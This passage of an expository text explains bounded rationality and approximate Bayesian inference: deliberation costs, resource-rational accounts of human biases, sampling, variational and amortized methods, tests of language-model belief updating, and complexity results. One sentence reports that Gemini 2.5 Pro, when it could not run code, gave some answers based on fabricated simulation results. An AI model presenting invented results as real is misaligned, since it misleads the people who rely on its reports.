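Ortega and colleagues reply with an agent that never reasons about the resources its deliberation uses. It tries to maximize its utility, runs out of resources at a moment it could not foresee, and acts on the policy it has reached. To an outside observer, it still appears to have weighed utility against the use of those resources.

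### A price for departing from the default

Ortega and colleagues describe this apparent trade-off mathematically. The agent begins with a default policy p0, which gives the probability of each choice before any deliberation. Deliberation changes it to a new policy p. The cost of the change is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The agent then behaves as if it were maximizing

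Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log [p(x) / p0(x)]

The first term is the expected utility, and the second is the cost of moving away from the default. The solution is

p(x) = p0(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The parameter β (α in their notation) sets how much utility the agent must gain to justify each unit of divergence. As β approaches zero, deliberation becomes prohibitively expensive and the agent keeps its default policy. As β grows without limit, deliberation becomes free and the agent always takes the best action, provided that the default gives it some probability.

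For example, suppose the default policy chooses A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and B is worth 1 more than A. The agent then chooses B 40% of the time with β = 1 and 97% of the time with β = 5.

An agent can choose actions with exactly these probabilities without calculating them. It draws an action from the default policy and accepts it with probability exp(β(U − U*)), where U* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the action, it draws again. In the example, it always accepts B, and with β = 1 it accepts A 37% of the time. It needs about two draws on average with β = 1 and about five with β = 5. This procedure is a randomized form of satisficing. In a simulation with a million policies, Ortega and colleagues found that the number of draws rose roughly in proportion to β, while each increase in β improved the chosen policy by less. The number of draws depends on the proportion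 of good options rather than the total number of options.

The logarithm in the measure of effort comes from a model of search. If a fraction P of the options is acceptable, finding one takes 1/P random draws on average. Ortega and colleagues require the measure to vary continuously with P, to rise as P falls, and to add up across the stages of a search. Only a multiple of −log P meets all three conditions.

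This measure of cost can differ greatly from the time a computation takes. The measure is logarithmic, so finding a one-in-a-thousand option has three times the cost of finding a one-in-ten option but takes a hundred times as many draws. The difference is larger when each option is hard to evaluate. In a chess position with 30 legal moves and a uniform default policy, the cost of settling on one move is log 30, or about 3.4, whether the move is an obvious recapture or takes hours of analysis to find. The measure also ignores memory. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the exact relationship between their information cost and the time and memory that computer scientists measure. A designer therefore can't use their theory to predict what value of β a particular machine will achieve.

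### Explaining human errors as economies

Cognitive scientists who compare people with the best program for a limited mind also have to decide how much gain in accuracy justifies a given amount of thinking. Lieder and Griffiths (2019), in *Resource-rational analysis*, explain human behaviour by looking for the mental algorithm that best balances accuracy against the thinking it requires.

Lieder applies the method to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. In his model, a person starts from that number and makes small random adjustments that gradually lead to the correct distribution of estimates. After 250 adjustments, the starting number no longer affects the estimate. But each adjustment takes time, so the best compromise between speed and accuracy is often to stop after only a few, which leaves the estimate biased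 towards the starting number. The model predicts that the bias grows with the penalty for taking time and shrinks with the penalty for errors, and Lieder reports that two experiments confirmed both predictions.

Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to explain why people often change their beliefs too little. They assume that a person wants to get as close as possible to the posterior given by Bayes' rule but pays λ for each unit of divergence from their previous belief. The best compromise is

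new belief ∝ (likelihood)^(1/(1+λ)) × previous belief

where the likelihood is the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and "∝" means that the results are rescaled to sum to 1. With λ = 0, this is Bayes' rule. With any higher λ, the person gives the evidence less weight but keeps the full weight of the previous belief.

Zhu and colleagues tested the formula on data from a classic experiment. The experimenter has two bags of poker chips, one mostly red and the other mostly blue in the reverse proportions. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws chips from it in front of the participants, returning each chip to the bag. As new draws come in, the participants report how likely it is that the chips are coming from the mostly red bag. The proportions are known, so researchers can compare each report with the exact posterior. They fit the equation

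log(new odds) = a × log(likelihood ratio) + b × log(previous odds)

in which Bayes' rule requires a and b both to be 1. The limited-computation formula also requires b to be 1 but allows a to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

Zhu and colleagues combined estimates of a that a 2019 meta-analysis by Benjamin had collected from eight papers, one of which lacked the standard errors needed for the average. The average was 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.48). For example, if the bags are 70% and 30% red and the first sample is three red chips, Bayes' rule gives a 93% probability that they came from the mostly red bag. With a at 0.47, a participant would say about 77%.

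The value of a fits the formula with λ at about 1.1, but b does not. It averaged 0.90 (interval 0.88 to 0.91), so people also gave too little weight to their own previous beliefs. At that rate, a piece of evidence would keep only about 35% of its original influence after ten further updates. The low value of a is also weak evidence that limited computation is the cause, because psychologists had known since the 1960s that people underweight evidence in these experiments, and λ is inferred from the same reports it is meant to explain. A later journal article with the same main title, *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* (2025), finds that the theory's predictions agree with those of several step-by-step models of approximate inference, but these models may make the same assumption about the cause.

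An average can also hide two different patterns of behaviour. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) examines how people revise their beliefs about an AI system's performance after feedback. Many of their reported beliefs did not change at all, and the rest followed the feedback much more closely than the average suggested. If half of the reports in the poker-chip experiments did not change and the other half followed Bayes' rule exactly, *a* would be about 0.5, although nobody had given the evidence half its proper weight.

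### Can a suitable cost excuse anything?

Ortega and colleagues point out that for any policy, someone can construct an objective that makes it optimal. This is the main difficulty for resource-rational explanations. A researcher who chooses the costs after seeing the behaviour can present almost any error as a sensible way to save resources. Lieder's procedure lets the researcher revise the assumed costs and algorithms when the predictions fail, and stop once the assumptions are sufficiently realistic.

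Polarization shows how much this freedom matters. People sometimes become more confident in a belief after receiving evidence against it. Zhu and colleagues' formula rules this out, because an exponent between 0 and 1 can weaken the effect of evidence but never reverse it. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) keeps the divergence-based cost but adds a utility for holding particular beliefs, and its simulations reproduce both polarization and confirmation bias, at least qualitatively. The added term may describe something real, since people have reasons to keep beliefs that matter to them. But unless researchers measure that utility separately, the model can fit belief changes in either direction. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum has argued from such evidence that human belief updating is not Bayesian. Haydar replies in *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?* (2025) that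 the behaviour is compatible with Bayesian accounts.

The best defence is to change the cost and see whether behaviour changes as predicted, as Lieder's anchoring experiments did. An analysis can also find that people fall short. Lieder and his collaborators worked out the best strategies for choosing among gambles with a known cost for looking up each payoff, and estimated that people were on average at most 88% as resource-rational as they could be. Successfully explaining a belief this way doesn't make it accurate. *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* argues that a mind that only approximates Bayesian computations is far from reasoning like a capable data scientist, though the paper allows that rationality under resource limits may be a sound research method.

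### Reasoning effort in language models

The same decision about when to stop now arises with language models. Many write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and those used as agents can also search files, run programs and check results. Each step uses tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) reviews several attempts to control this effort. Ares, a system from 2026, selects a level of reasoning for each step and reportedly uses up to 52.7% fewer reasoning tokens with a similar success rate. Another system, BoundaryRouter, selects whether a model answers a question directly or works through it as an agent. Both systems choose from a fixed set of options, much like Lieder's model of strategy selection.

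Yin and Feng propose that an agent should first estimate which files and steps a task requires, then try the smallest plan that might work, and widen its search only if a test fails. They call this E3, for "estimate, execute, expand". To measure wasted effort, they combine running time, tokens, tool calls and files read into a single cost, and calculate

(actual cost − minimum cost) / minimum cost

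A value of 4 means that the agent spent five times as much as necessary.

The main experiment used 121 simulated programming edits, split almost equally among changes to one file, changes to several files, and changes that also affected a file that a simple text search would miss. The simulator supplied the minimum effort each edit required. The experiment compared hand-written procedures and used no language model, so that every procedure was equally able to make an edit once it had found the right place.

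| Procedure | Tasks solved | Mean cost | Mean wasted effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every file first | 100% | 122.9 | 12.90 |
| Fixed search-and-edit loop | 66.9% | 17.2 | 1.29 (solved tasks only) |
| Read what a search finds and follow its links | 100% | 22.1 | 1.21 |
| E3 | 100% | 18.6 | 0.55 |

E3 used 16% fewer resources than the third procedure. This is a fairer comparison than its 85% saving over reading everything, which Yin and Feng designed as an extreme case. E3 saved over 40% on the two easier groups of tasks but used more resources than the third procedure on the hardest group, where it sometimes had to try a small plan, fail and expand. Its initial estimates were often wrong. When Yin and Feng reworded the instructions to remove the cues that the estimator relied on, its accuracy fell from 85% to 67%, but E3 still solved every task, using 9% more resources. Without the ability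 to expand, it had solved only 85% of the original tasks. Recovering from a wrong estimate depends on a test that reliably detects an incomplete edit, which many real tasks lack.

Yin and Feng also tested three sets of instructions on GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. Under each set, the model made five edits to a real software library, three times each. The effect was much smaller. Even when told to read everything first, the model opened only one to four files. It used an average of 80,503 tokens per task with the E3 instructions, 83,878 with a plain search-and-edit loop and 98,611 with instructions to be thorough. It passed 14 of 15 runs with E3, all 15 with the plain loop and 12 with the thorough instructions. A limit on the provider's service caused E3's one failure. On the two simplest edits, the differences were within the noise. E3 used fewer tokens than the plain loop only because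 of a single task, without which it would have used about 8% more. The simulation shows that a good rule for expanding a search can save effort, but on this small test GPT-4o gained little from instructions to judge a task's difficulty first.

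## How approximate inference works

A program that can decide when to stop computing still needs a method that gives useful answers without finishing the exact calculation. For probabilities, most such methods fall into three families. Sampling estimates the posterior distribution from random simulated cases. Variational methods approximate it with a simpler distribution. Amortized inference trains a neural network on many problems in advance so it can answer a new one almost immediately.

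A Bayesian network with two causes and one symptom can show how each method works. Disease A affects 2% of people and disease B affects 1%, independently of each other. These probabilities, before any evidence, are the prior. The symptom appears in 90% of people who have either disease or both, and in one in 10,000 of those who have neither. For a patient with the symptom, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 66.2% for "A only", 32.8% for "B only", 0.7% for "both" and 0.4% for "neither". The total probability is 66.9% for A and 33.4% for B. This posterior has two peaks, "A only" and "B only", and the states between them, "both" and "neither", are very improbable.

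The exact calculation multiplies the prior probability of each of the four states by the probability of the symptom in that state, then divides each product by the sum of all four, 0.0269. With 60 possible diseases, the sum would have 2^60 terms.

### Sampling

The simplest use of sampling is to estimate how common the symptom is. The program simulates a patient by using the network's probabilities to choose at random whether the patient has each disease and then whether they have the symptom. It repeats this N times and reports the fraction of simulated patients with the symptom.

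Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the error. The estimate is within ε of the true probability, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, N is ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400. The number of variables doesn't appear in the formula, so the same count is enough for three variables or three thousand. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many samples, about 1.84 million. The bound is on absolute error, so an estimate of 0.018 for the symptom, whose true probability is 0.027, would count as accurate to within 0.01.

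Diagnosis requires a probability given the evidence. The obvious approach, rejection sampling, discards every simulated patient without the symptom and counts how many of the rest have A. Only 2.7% of the patients remain, so the program must simulate about 685,000 to keep 18,400. Now suppose the evidence consists of thirty independent yes-or-no findings, each with probability one half. Their combined probability is 2^-30, so the program keeps about one patient in 1.07 billion and has to simulate about 20 trillion. At a million patients a second, this takes about 230 days, and ten more findings would raise it to more than 600 years. A general agent would face this problem all the time, because any detailed set of observations is improbable as a whole.

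The program can avoid discarding samples by fixing the findings in advance and weighting each simulated patient by the probability of those findings. But 97% of simulated patients have neither disease and get a weight of 0.0001 instead of 0.9, so nearly all the information still comes from the other 3%.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) concentrates on states that fit the evidence. The program starts from any state and repeatedly makes random changes, following rules that make it visit each state, in the long run, in proportion to that state's posterior probability. In Gibbs sampling, a common version, each step picks one variable and redraws its value from its probability distribution given the evidence and the current values of the other variables. This distribution depends only on ratios between the products, so the program never has to calculate their sum.

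Suppose the current state is "A only". Redrawing B leads to "both" with a probability of 1%, and redrawing A leads to "neither" with a probability of about 0.5%. The program must pass through one of these improbable states to reach "B only". If it picks a disease at random at each step, it takes about 260 steps on average to reach "B only" and about 130 to return, so a long run gives the right posterior. But a run of 50 steps that starts from "A only" has more than an 80% chance of never reaching "B only", and would then estimate its probability as zero. If "both" and "neither" were a thousand times less probable, each crossing would take about a thousand times as long. Specialists call this slow mixing.

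An MCMC run that has missed a peak may look just like one that has converged. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (Farquhar, 2022) points out that the samples are provably good after enough steps, but that there is no way to know for sure that the program has taken enough. Successive samples are also correlated, so the Hoeffding count, which assumes independence, doesn't apply. The estimates are still guaranteed to converge to the exact posterior as the number of steps grows without limit. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) recommends MCMC when precision is worth the extra computation, for example with a small dataset that took twenty years to collect.

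### Variational methods

Variational inference replaces random sampling with optimization. The designer chooses a family of distributions that are easy to compute with, and the program looks for the member q that is closest to the posterior p. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Ortega and colleagues used as a cost of deliberation:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(z) log [q(z) / p(z)]

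Here z runs over the possible states. The program can't calculate this directly, because p depends on the intractable sum. It can instead maximize the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO(q) = Σ q(z) log [P(z, evidence) / q(z)]

This uses only the individual products. The ELBO equals the log probability of the evidence minus KL(q‖p). Since the probability of the evidence doesn't depend on q, the distribution with the highest ELBO also has the lowest divergence.

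The most common choice, the mean-field family, treats the variables as independent. In the medical example, q then consists of one probability for A and one for B. The best pair is 99.4% for A and 1.1% for B, while the exact posterior gives 66.9% and 33.4%. The ELBO is −4.01 and the logarithm of the symptom's probability is −3.61, so the divergence is 0.40. On a large problem, the program could compute the ELBO but not how far q was from the posterior.

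The overconfidence comes from the direction of the divergence. Because q weights each term, the divergence penalizes q heavily for giving a noticeable probability to a nearly impossible state, but very little for ignoring a probable one. If q gave A and B their correct probabilities and treated them as independent, it would imply a 22% chance of "both" and a 22% chance of "neither". The divergence would then be 1.40, so the optimization assigns little probability to "B only" instead. The optimization can also settle on the wrong peak. A program that starts at "B only" and adjusts one probability at a time ends with 98.7% for B and 2.3% for A, and no small change improves the result.

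Blei and colleagues confirm that variational inference generally underestimates the spread of the posterior, but say this may be acceptable for some tasks. They recommend the method for very large problems, such as fitting a model to a billion documents for a search engine. Variational inference has no general guarantee like that of MCMC, because more computation can only bring q closer to the best member of the chosen family. There are guarantees for particular quantities, however. *Statistical Inference in Mean-Field Variational Bayes* (2019) shows that, for a class of models with unobserved variables, the mean-field estimate of the parameters is as accurate as the exact posterior average once there is enough data. This result covers only the centre of the distribution, so the paper proposes a separate resampling method to estimate the spread.

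Treating variables as independent does less harm in some models than in the medical example. Farquhar studies neural networks in which each connection strength has a probability distribution. He proves that in a wide enough network with at least two hidden layers, independent distributions over the strengths can produce almost any distribution of predictions. He doesn't show that variational inference finds these solutions. But treating the strengths as independent takes much less computation. Doubling a layer's width multiplies the computation needed to use it by 4 with independent strengths, and by 4,096 with a method that models every correlation. Farquhar suggests that for many applications a larger network with a cruder approximation may be a better use of the same computer.

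### Amortized inference

Sampling and variational inference normally start afresh with each new patient. Amortized inference does most of its computation once, when it trains a neural network. In the medical example, the program simulates many patients and uses them to train a network that takes a patient's findings and outputs a probability for each disease. After each simulated patient, the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce the penalty −log q, where q is the probability the network gave to the true diagnosis. Among simulated patients with the symptom, 66.9% have A. The average penalty for this group is lowest when the network outputs exactly that figure for A, so the program can train the network without calculating a posterior.

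In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) extend this to whole datasets. Their prior-fitted networks are transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. To train one, they draw a random rule from the prior, generate a dataset from the rule, hide some of the answers, and have the network predict them from the rest. Given a real dataset, the trained network makes its predictions in a single pass. Müller and colleagues prove that the average training penalty equals the average of KL(p‖q) plus a constant, where p is the exact prediction and q is the network's. KL in this direction is large when q gives very little probability to an outcome that is probable under p. The predictions are exact if the network can represent the exact answer and training finds the best settings.

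They tested the method on Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves, with unknown settings that made exact inference impossible. By their measure, the network's predictions were closer to the exact ones than those of NUTS, a leading MCMC method, and came 1,000 to 8,000 times faster, not counting training. As *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) explains, the method moves the computation from each new dataset to a single period of pretraining, so it saves computation overall only when enough similar problems follow. *Universal priors* (2026) tested a pretrained transformer on problems simple enough to solve exactly and found that its estimates were very close to the exact ones.

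The guarantee covers only the average over problems drawn from the prior. In the medical example, patients with the symptom make up 2.7% of the simulations, so errors about them get only 2.7% of the weight in the penalty. Thirty findings with a combined probability of 2^-30 would almost never appear together in training, so the network would have to extrapolate from other cases. Rare evidence is therefore a problem here, as it is in rejection sampling, although the network may generalize well enough to handle it.

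The network's accuracy is not guaranteed outside its training distribution. Suppose an outbreak raises the frequency of B from 1% to 10%. For a patient with the symptom, the exact posterior is now 17% for A and 85% for B, but the network still outputs 67% and 33%. Exact inference with the old prior would make the same mistake, but the designer could correct it by changing one number. The network would need retraining unless the frequency of B was one of its inputs.

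### GFlowNets

A neural network that outputs separate probabilities for A and B can't express that the patient almost certainly has exactly one of them. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, can because they build a complete state step by step, and each choice can depend on the earlier ones. They are trained to produce each complete state with probability proportional to a reward the designer defines (*GFlowNet Foundations*, 2021). If the reward is the state's prior probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence given that state, a perfectly trained GFlowNet draws samples from the posterior.

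In the example, a GFlowNet could choose first whether the patient has A and then whether they have B. The rewards are 0.01782 for "A only", 0.00882 for "B only", 0.00018 for "both" and about 0.0001 for "neither". The correct policy includes A with a probability of 66.9%. It then includes B with a probability of 1% if it has included A, and 98.9% if it has not. Training adjusts the policy and a constant Z until every sequence of choices satisfies

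Z × P(sequence) = R(state)

For "A only", this gives 0.0269 × 0.669 × 0.99 = 0.0178. Z is the sum that exact inference would have to calculate. If several sequences can produce the same object, the equation needs another factor that divides the reward among them.

*Avoid What You Know* (2026) notes that a GFlowNet that satisfies the equation for every sequence matches the reward exactly. But training usually relies on sequences the GFlowNet itself generates, and it may keep returning to a region it already models well. In one of the paper's examples, a GFlowNet drew too many samples from such a region and misrepresented the others. If training never includes B without A, the result is as misleading as an MCMC run that never leaves the first peak.

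A GFlowNet can do better than MCMC when the peaks follow a pattern. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) gives the example of three known peaks that seem to lie on a grid, from which a trained network might predict the position of a fourth. According to *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026), researchers have applied GFlowNets to molecule design, evolutionary trees and language model fine-tuning. Some proposals for safe AI also rely on them.

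### Tests of language models

Language models learn to predict text without anyone specifying a prior for them. *Everything Is Prediction* nevertheless interprets them as amortized predictors, which infer from the text so far what kind of text is likely to follow. If they did this exactly, the order of interchangeable examples in a prompt would not affect their predictions, but the paper reports that it does.

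*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of the updates in models of up to about 15 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. In one case, it compared the probabilities a model gave to Shakespeare and Jane Austen as the speaker's favourite author, before and after a remark about the speaker's taste in books. It also measured the probability the model gave to the remark for each author, which determines the update that Bayes' rule requires. In a table of ten models, the slope of the actual updates against the required ones ranged from 0.30 to 0.48. Exact updating would give 1, so the models updated too little, though larger models usually came closer. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) gives an example of the opposite error, in which a model ignored its strong prior and gave a hypothesis a probability of 0.51,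 while an explicit Bayesian calculation gave 0.74.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to train models to update better. In their test, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user in each of five rounds, and learns after each round which flight the user chose. There are only 624 possible users, so exact inference is easy, and a program using it reached 81% accuracy after five rounds. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from 2024, was 37% accurate after both the first round and the fifth, when guessing would give 33%. Training it on the exact program's recommendations raised its final accuracy to 76%, while training it on the correct answers raised it only to 61%, even though the program often guessed wrong in the early rounds. Training on the program's recommendations amounts to amortized inference with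 an exact reasoner as the teacher, and it also improved the models' recommendations for hotels and online shopping.

Newer models that write out their reasoning do much better. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, generated fictional worlds, each with eight classes of protein and six experiments, and gave the models all the relevant probabilities. Each model had to identify a protein's class by choosing experiments and stating a posterior after each result. Without written reasoning, all five models gave the true class a final probability more than 30 percentage points below an exact reasoner's. The three models that could write out their reasoning came close to the exact posterior when they did so, and Gemma 4 31B identified the class as well as the exact reasoner.

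In a harder version of the task, the probabilities of the results had no simple formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified numerical simulation as necessary. When it could run code, it wrote a sampling program and matched the reference reasoner, but otherwise its answers were poor, some based on fabricated simulation results.

These tests were small, with 40 runs in each setting, and the prompts supplied a prior and likelihoods that an agent would normally have to work out itself. The models were also less consistent across conversations than within one. When Filbry and colleagues asked about related future events in separate conversations, the answers usually broke a basic rule of probability in more than half of the scenarios. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

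Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, found that GPT-5 broke the rules of probability less seriously than people did when judging election outcomes. However, a model can follow these rules and still respond wrongly to new evidence. It may also act on different beliefs from those it states. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) treats this as a separate question from whether the stated beliefs are coherent.

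### Closeness to the posterior or better decisions

Filbry and colleagues scored both the stated probabilities and the success of the experiments because an error in one need not affect the other. In the protein task, newer models without written reasoning often identified the most probable class but gave it too high or too low a probability. Identifying the most probable class is enough for a single guess, but an inaccurate probability can lead to a poor choice of the next experiment.

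Farquhar argues that closeness to the posterior is the wrong way to rank approximations. Under the classical arguments for Bayes' rule, every departure from it is irrational, so those arguments can't show that one approximation is better than another. Measures of distance can rank approximations, but different measures give different rankings. The table compares the exact posterior in the medical example with the best approximations in which A and B are independent, one for each direction of the divergence.

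| State | Exact posterior | Lowest KL(q‖p) | Lowest KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 66.2% | 98.4% | 44.5% |
| B only | 32.8% | less than 0.1% | 11.1% |
| Both | 0.7% | 1.0% | 22.4% |
| Neither | 0.4% | 0.6% | 22.1% |

Which approximation is better depends on the decision. Suppose leaving B untreated causes a loss of 100 and a drug that cures it costs 10. The exact posterior gives an expected loss of 33 without the drug, so the doctor should prescribe it. The approximation with the lowest KL(p‖q) gives the same loss, because its total probability for B is correct, but the one with the lowest KL(q‖p) gives a loss of about 1 and leads the doctor to withhold the drug. Now suppose a test for some third cause costs 5 and is worth 50 if the patient has neither disease. Under the exact posterior, its expected benefit is about 0.2. The approximation with the lowest KL(q‖p) correctly leads the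 doctor to skip the test, while the other gives an expected benefit of 11 and leads the doctor to order it unnecessarily. If the doctor only wants to know which disease is more probable, both approximations give the right answer.

Farquhar therefore proposes judging an approximation by the expected utility of the decisions based on it, measured on data not used for training. As with bounded optimality, the designer has to know what the decisions are worth and assume that future problems will resemble the test data.

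An approximation that is close to the posterior by a strict enough measure limits the loss from every decision. If no event's probability is wrong by more than ε, an agent whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 loses at most 2ε in expected utility by acting on the approximation. But a particular decision may need far less accuracy. The approximation with the lowest KL(q‖p) correctly identifies the more probable disease, even though its probabilities are wrong by up to 33 percentage points and the bound therefore allows a loss of 0.66.

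As Farquhar suggests, designers who can't list an agent's decisions in advance can test for abilities that good Bayesian reasoning should provide, such as updating repeatedly as data arrive and recognizing which observation would be most informative. He acknowledges that passing these tests doesn't guarantee good performance elsewhere, because the same method may behave differently in a setting that looks very similar.

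## Whether approximation removes the intractability

Whether approximation removes the intractability of inference depends on what the approximation has to guarantee. Sampling, variational methods and trained networks all give up exactness to save computation, and people who use them often claim that only exact inference is intractable. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, a 2011 letter by Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, cites several cognitive scientists who make this claim and argues that it has no mathematical basis and is often provably wrong.

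### Additive and relative error

Let p be the exact probability and q the estimate. An additive guarantee limits the difference between them, and a relative guarantee limits their ratio:

additive: p − ε ≤ q ≤ p + ε

relative: p / (1 + ε) ≤ q ≤ p × (1 + ε)

In the medical example, the symptom has a probability of 0.0269. With ε at 0.05, an estimate of zero meets the additive guarantee, but the relative guarantee requires an estimate between 0.0256 and 0.0282.

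Approximation removes the intractability when the probability is unconditional, meaning that it involves no evidence. Computing such a probability exactly is #P-hard, but it is easy to estimate by sampling within a fixed additive error, because the number of samples required by Hoeffding's inequality doesn't depend on the size of the network.

Approximation stops helping when the error has to be extremely small. In a Bayesian network that encodes a logical formula with n variables, the exact answer is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n. An estimate with an error below 1/2^(n+1) can be rounded to give the exact count, so, as Kwisthout notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, the estimate is as hard to compute as the count. For sampling to reach this accuracy with 100 variables, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of about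 10^61.

Estimating a probability p to within a relative factor is intractable however large the factor is, even a million, because the estimate q would still reveal whether the formula is satisfiable. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, p is zero, so q must be zero too. If it has at least one, p is at least 1/2^n, so q must be above zero.

Roth's results also cover formulas that are easy to satisfy, so the difficulty is not limited to telling zero from nearly zero. A standard construction shows why. Suppose a host has five possible guests, and some pairs refuse to attend together. Each refusal is a rule of the form "not a or not b", and inviting nobody satisfies them all. Now suppose each guest is replaced with ten copies, which refuse to meet any copy of that guest's enemies. If the largest compatible group in the original five has m members, there are at least 1,023^m acceptable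 guest lists, because each member can be represented by any of the 1,023 non-empty sets of their copies. There are at most 32 times that many. An estimate within a factor of five is therefore enough to determine m. Finding the size of the largest compatible group is NP-hard, so estimating the number of lists is NP-hard too.

Weakening the guarantee in other ways may not help either. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* argues that several looser guarantees used in practice for counting problems do not lower the problems' computational complexity.

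### Adding evidence

An agent usually needs the probability of something given what it has observed. If it always answers 0.5, its additive error is never more than 0.5. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteeing any fixed error bound below 0.5 is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for every conditional probability in every Bayesian network unless P equals NP. According to Kwisthout, their proof holds even with only one observed variable and at most three parents per variable.

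The three-clause puzzle from the discussion of exact reasoning shows how such rough estimates can find an exact solution. Its clauses were "a or b", "not a or c", and "not b or not c". Suppose the evidence is that all three hold, and an algorithm estimates conditional probabilities with an error of at most 0.4. The exact probability of a is one half, so the estimate could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. If it is 0.3, the exact probability can't be 1, so at least one satisfying assignment makes a false. The procedure therefore sets a to false, simplifies the formula and estimates the probability of b. In the only remaining solution b is true, so the estimate is at least 0.6. The procedure sets b to true and estimates the probability of c, which is now certainly false, so the estimate is at most 0.4. Three rough estimates have solved the puzzle, and a hundred would solve one with 100 variables.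 If a formula has no solution, the procedure ends with an assignment that fails a quick check.

Evidence makes the problem harder because a conditional probability is a ratio, P(H and E) / P(E). In a puzzle with 100 variables and one solution, P(E) is 1/2^100. Sampling can estimate the numerator and denominator to within 0.01, but an error that large makes the estimates almost useless for computing the ratio. Randomized algorithms don't avoid the problem. Huggins explains that a fast randomized algorithm that succeeds with high probability would imply that such algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly, which complexity theorists doubt.

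### Finding the best explanation

An agent that only has to find the right hypothesis may not need accurate probabilities. Kwisthout and colleagues' main example is the most probable explanation, which is the most probable way to assign true or false to every hypothesis, given the evidence. They cite proofs that finding this explanation is NP-hard, as is finding one almost as probable. It is also NP-hard to find an explanation whose probability is at least some threshold, for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

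Kwisthout, in *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*, defines four kinds of approximation. In the first three, an explanation is nearly as probable as the best one, agrees with it on most variables, or ranks just below it. In the fourth, a method is likely to return the best explanation. In the medical example, where "A only" is the best explanation, "B only" ranks second and is half as probable, but it differs from "A only" on both diseases. "Both" differs on only one disease, but its probability is 0.7%. Kwisthout argues that all four kinds of approximation are intractable in general.

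### Choosing a good enough action

Farquhar's proposal to judge approximations by the decisions they lead to suggests another way to avoid the intractability, since a decision may need much less precision than a probability. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, examines this possibility for an agent with a fixed, finite set of actions, states of the world and payoffs. The agent receives a signal and has a circuit that describes exactly how the world produces it from the state and some random bits, but it has no table of how probable each signal is in each state.

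The doctor who must decide whether to treat disease B can serve as an example. Suppose a healthy patient without the drug is worth 110, anyone who takes the drug is worth 100, and an untreated patient with B is worth 10. The drug is then worth prescribing when the probability of B is above 10%. Liu proves that if no single action is best in every state, no polynomial-time method can always choose the best one, assuming that P differs from PP. This class includes NP and covers questions such as whether most assignments satisfy a formula. In the doctor's case, the proof would construct a test for which a positive result gives B a probability of

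9% + 2% × (fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula)

The doctor should then prescribe exactly when more than half of the assignments satisfy it.

A less demanding doctor could prescribe the drug to everyone. This always earns at least 100/110, or about 91%, of the best possible expected payoff. Liu proves that guaranteeing any higher fraction after every possible test result is intractable if P differs from NP, even when the test has only two possible results. The proof solves a formula one variable at a time, as in the puzzle above, but here the agent's choice of action is used to rule out a value at each step.

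The doctor might also accept poor decisions after a few results, as long as the average is good. If 1% of patients have B, never prescribing earns on average at least 99.2% of what the best use of any test could earn. Liu proves that guaranteeing more than this for all tests is again intractable, but the proof relies on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP and on tests with exponentially many possible results. If there are few possible results, sampling works. The doctor simulates many patients with and without B, counts how often each result occurs, and chooses the best action according to these counts.

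For a guarantee of 99.5% with 95% confidence, Liu's formula gives about 5.8 million simulated patients in each state if the test has 100 possible results, and about 59 trillion if the result consists of thirty yes-or-no findings. Being right on most inputs is therefore easier than being right on all of them, but how much easier depends on how varied the inputs are. A general agent that receives images or long texts will rarely see the same signal twice, so it can't rely on counts of identical signals.

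### Restrictions that make inference feasible

All of these hardness results place no restriction on the form of the network or the test. For exact inference, the best-known restriction is on treewidth, which measures how tangled the network is. Variable elimination on 1,000 yes-or-no variables with a treewidth of 10 produces at most about 1,000 tables of 2^11 entries, or 2 million numbers. With a treewidth of 40, the limit is 2 × 10^15 numbers. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the exponential part of its running time depends only on a quantity like treewidth and the rest grows polynomially with the size of the input.

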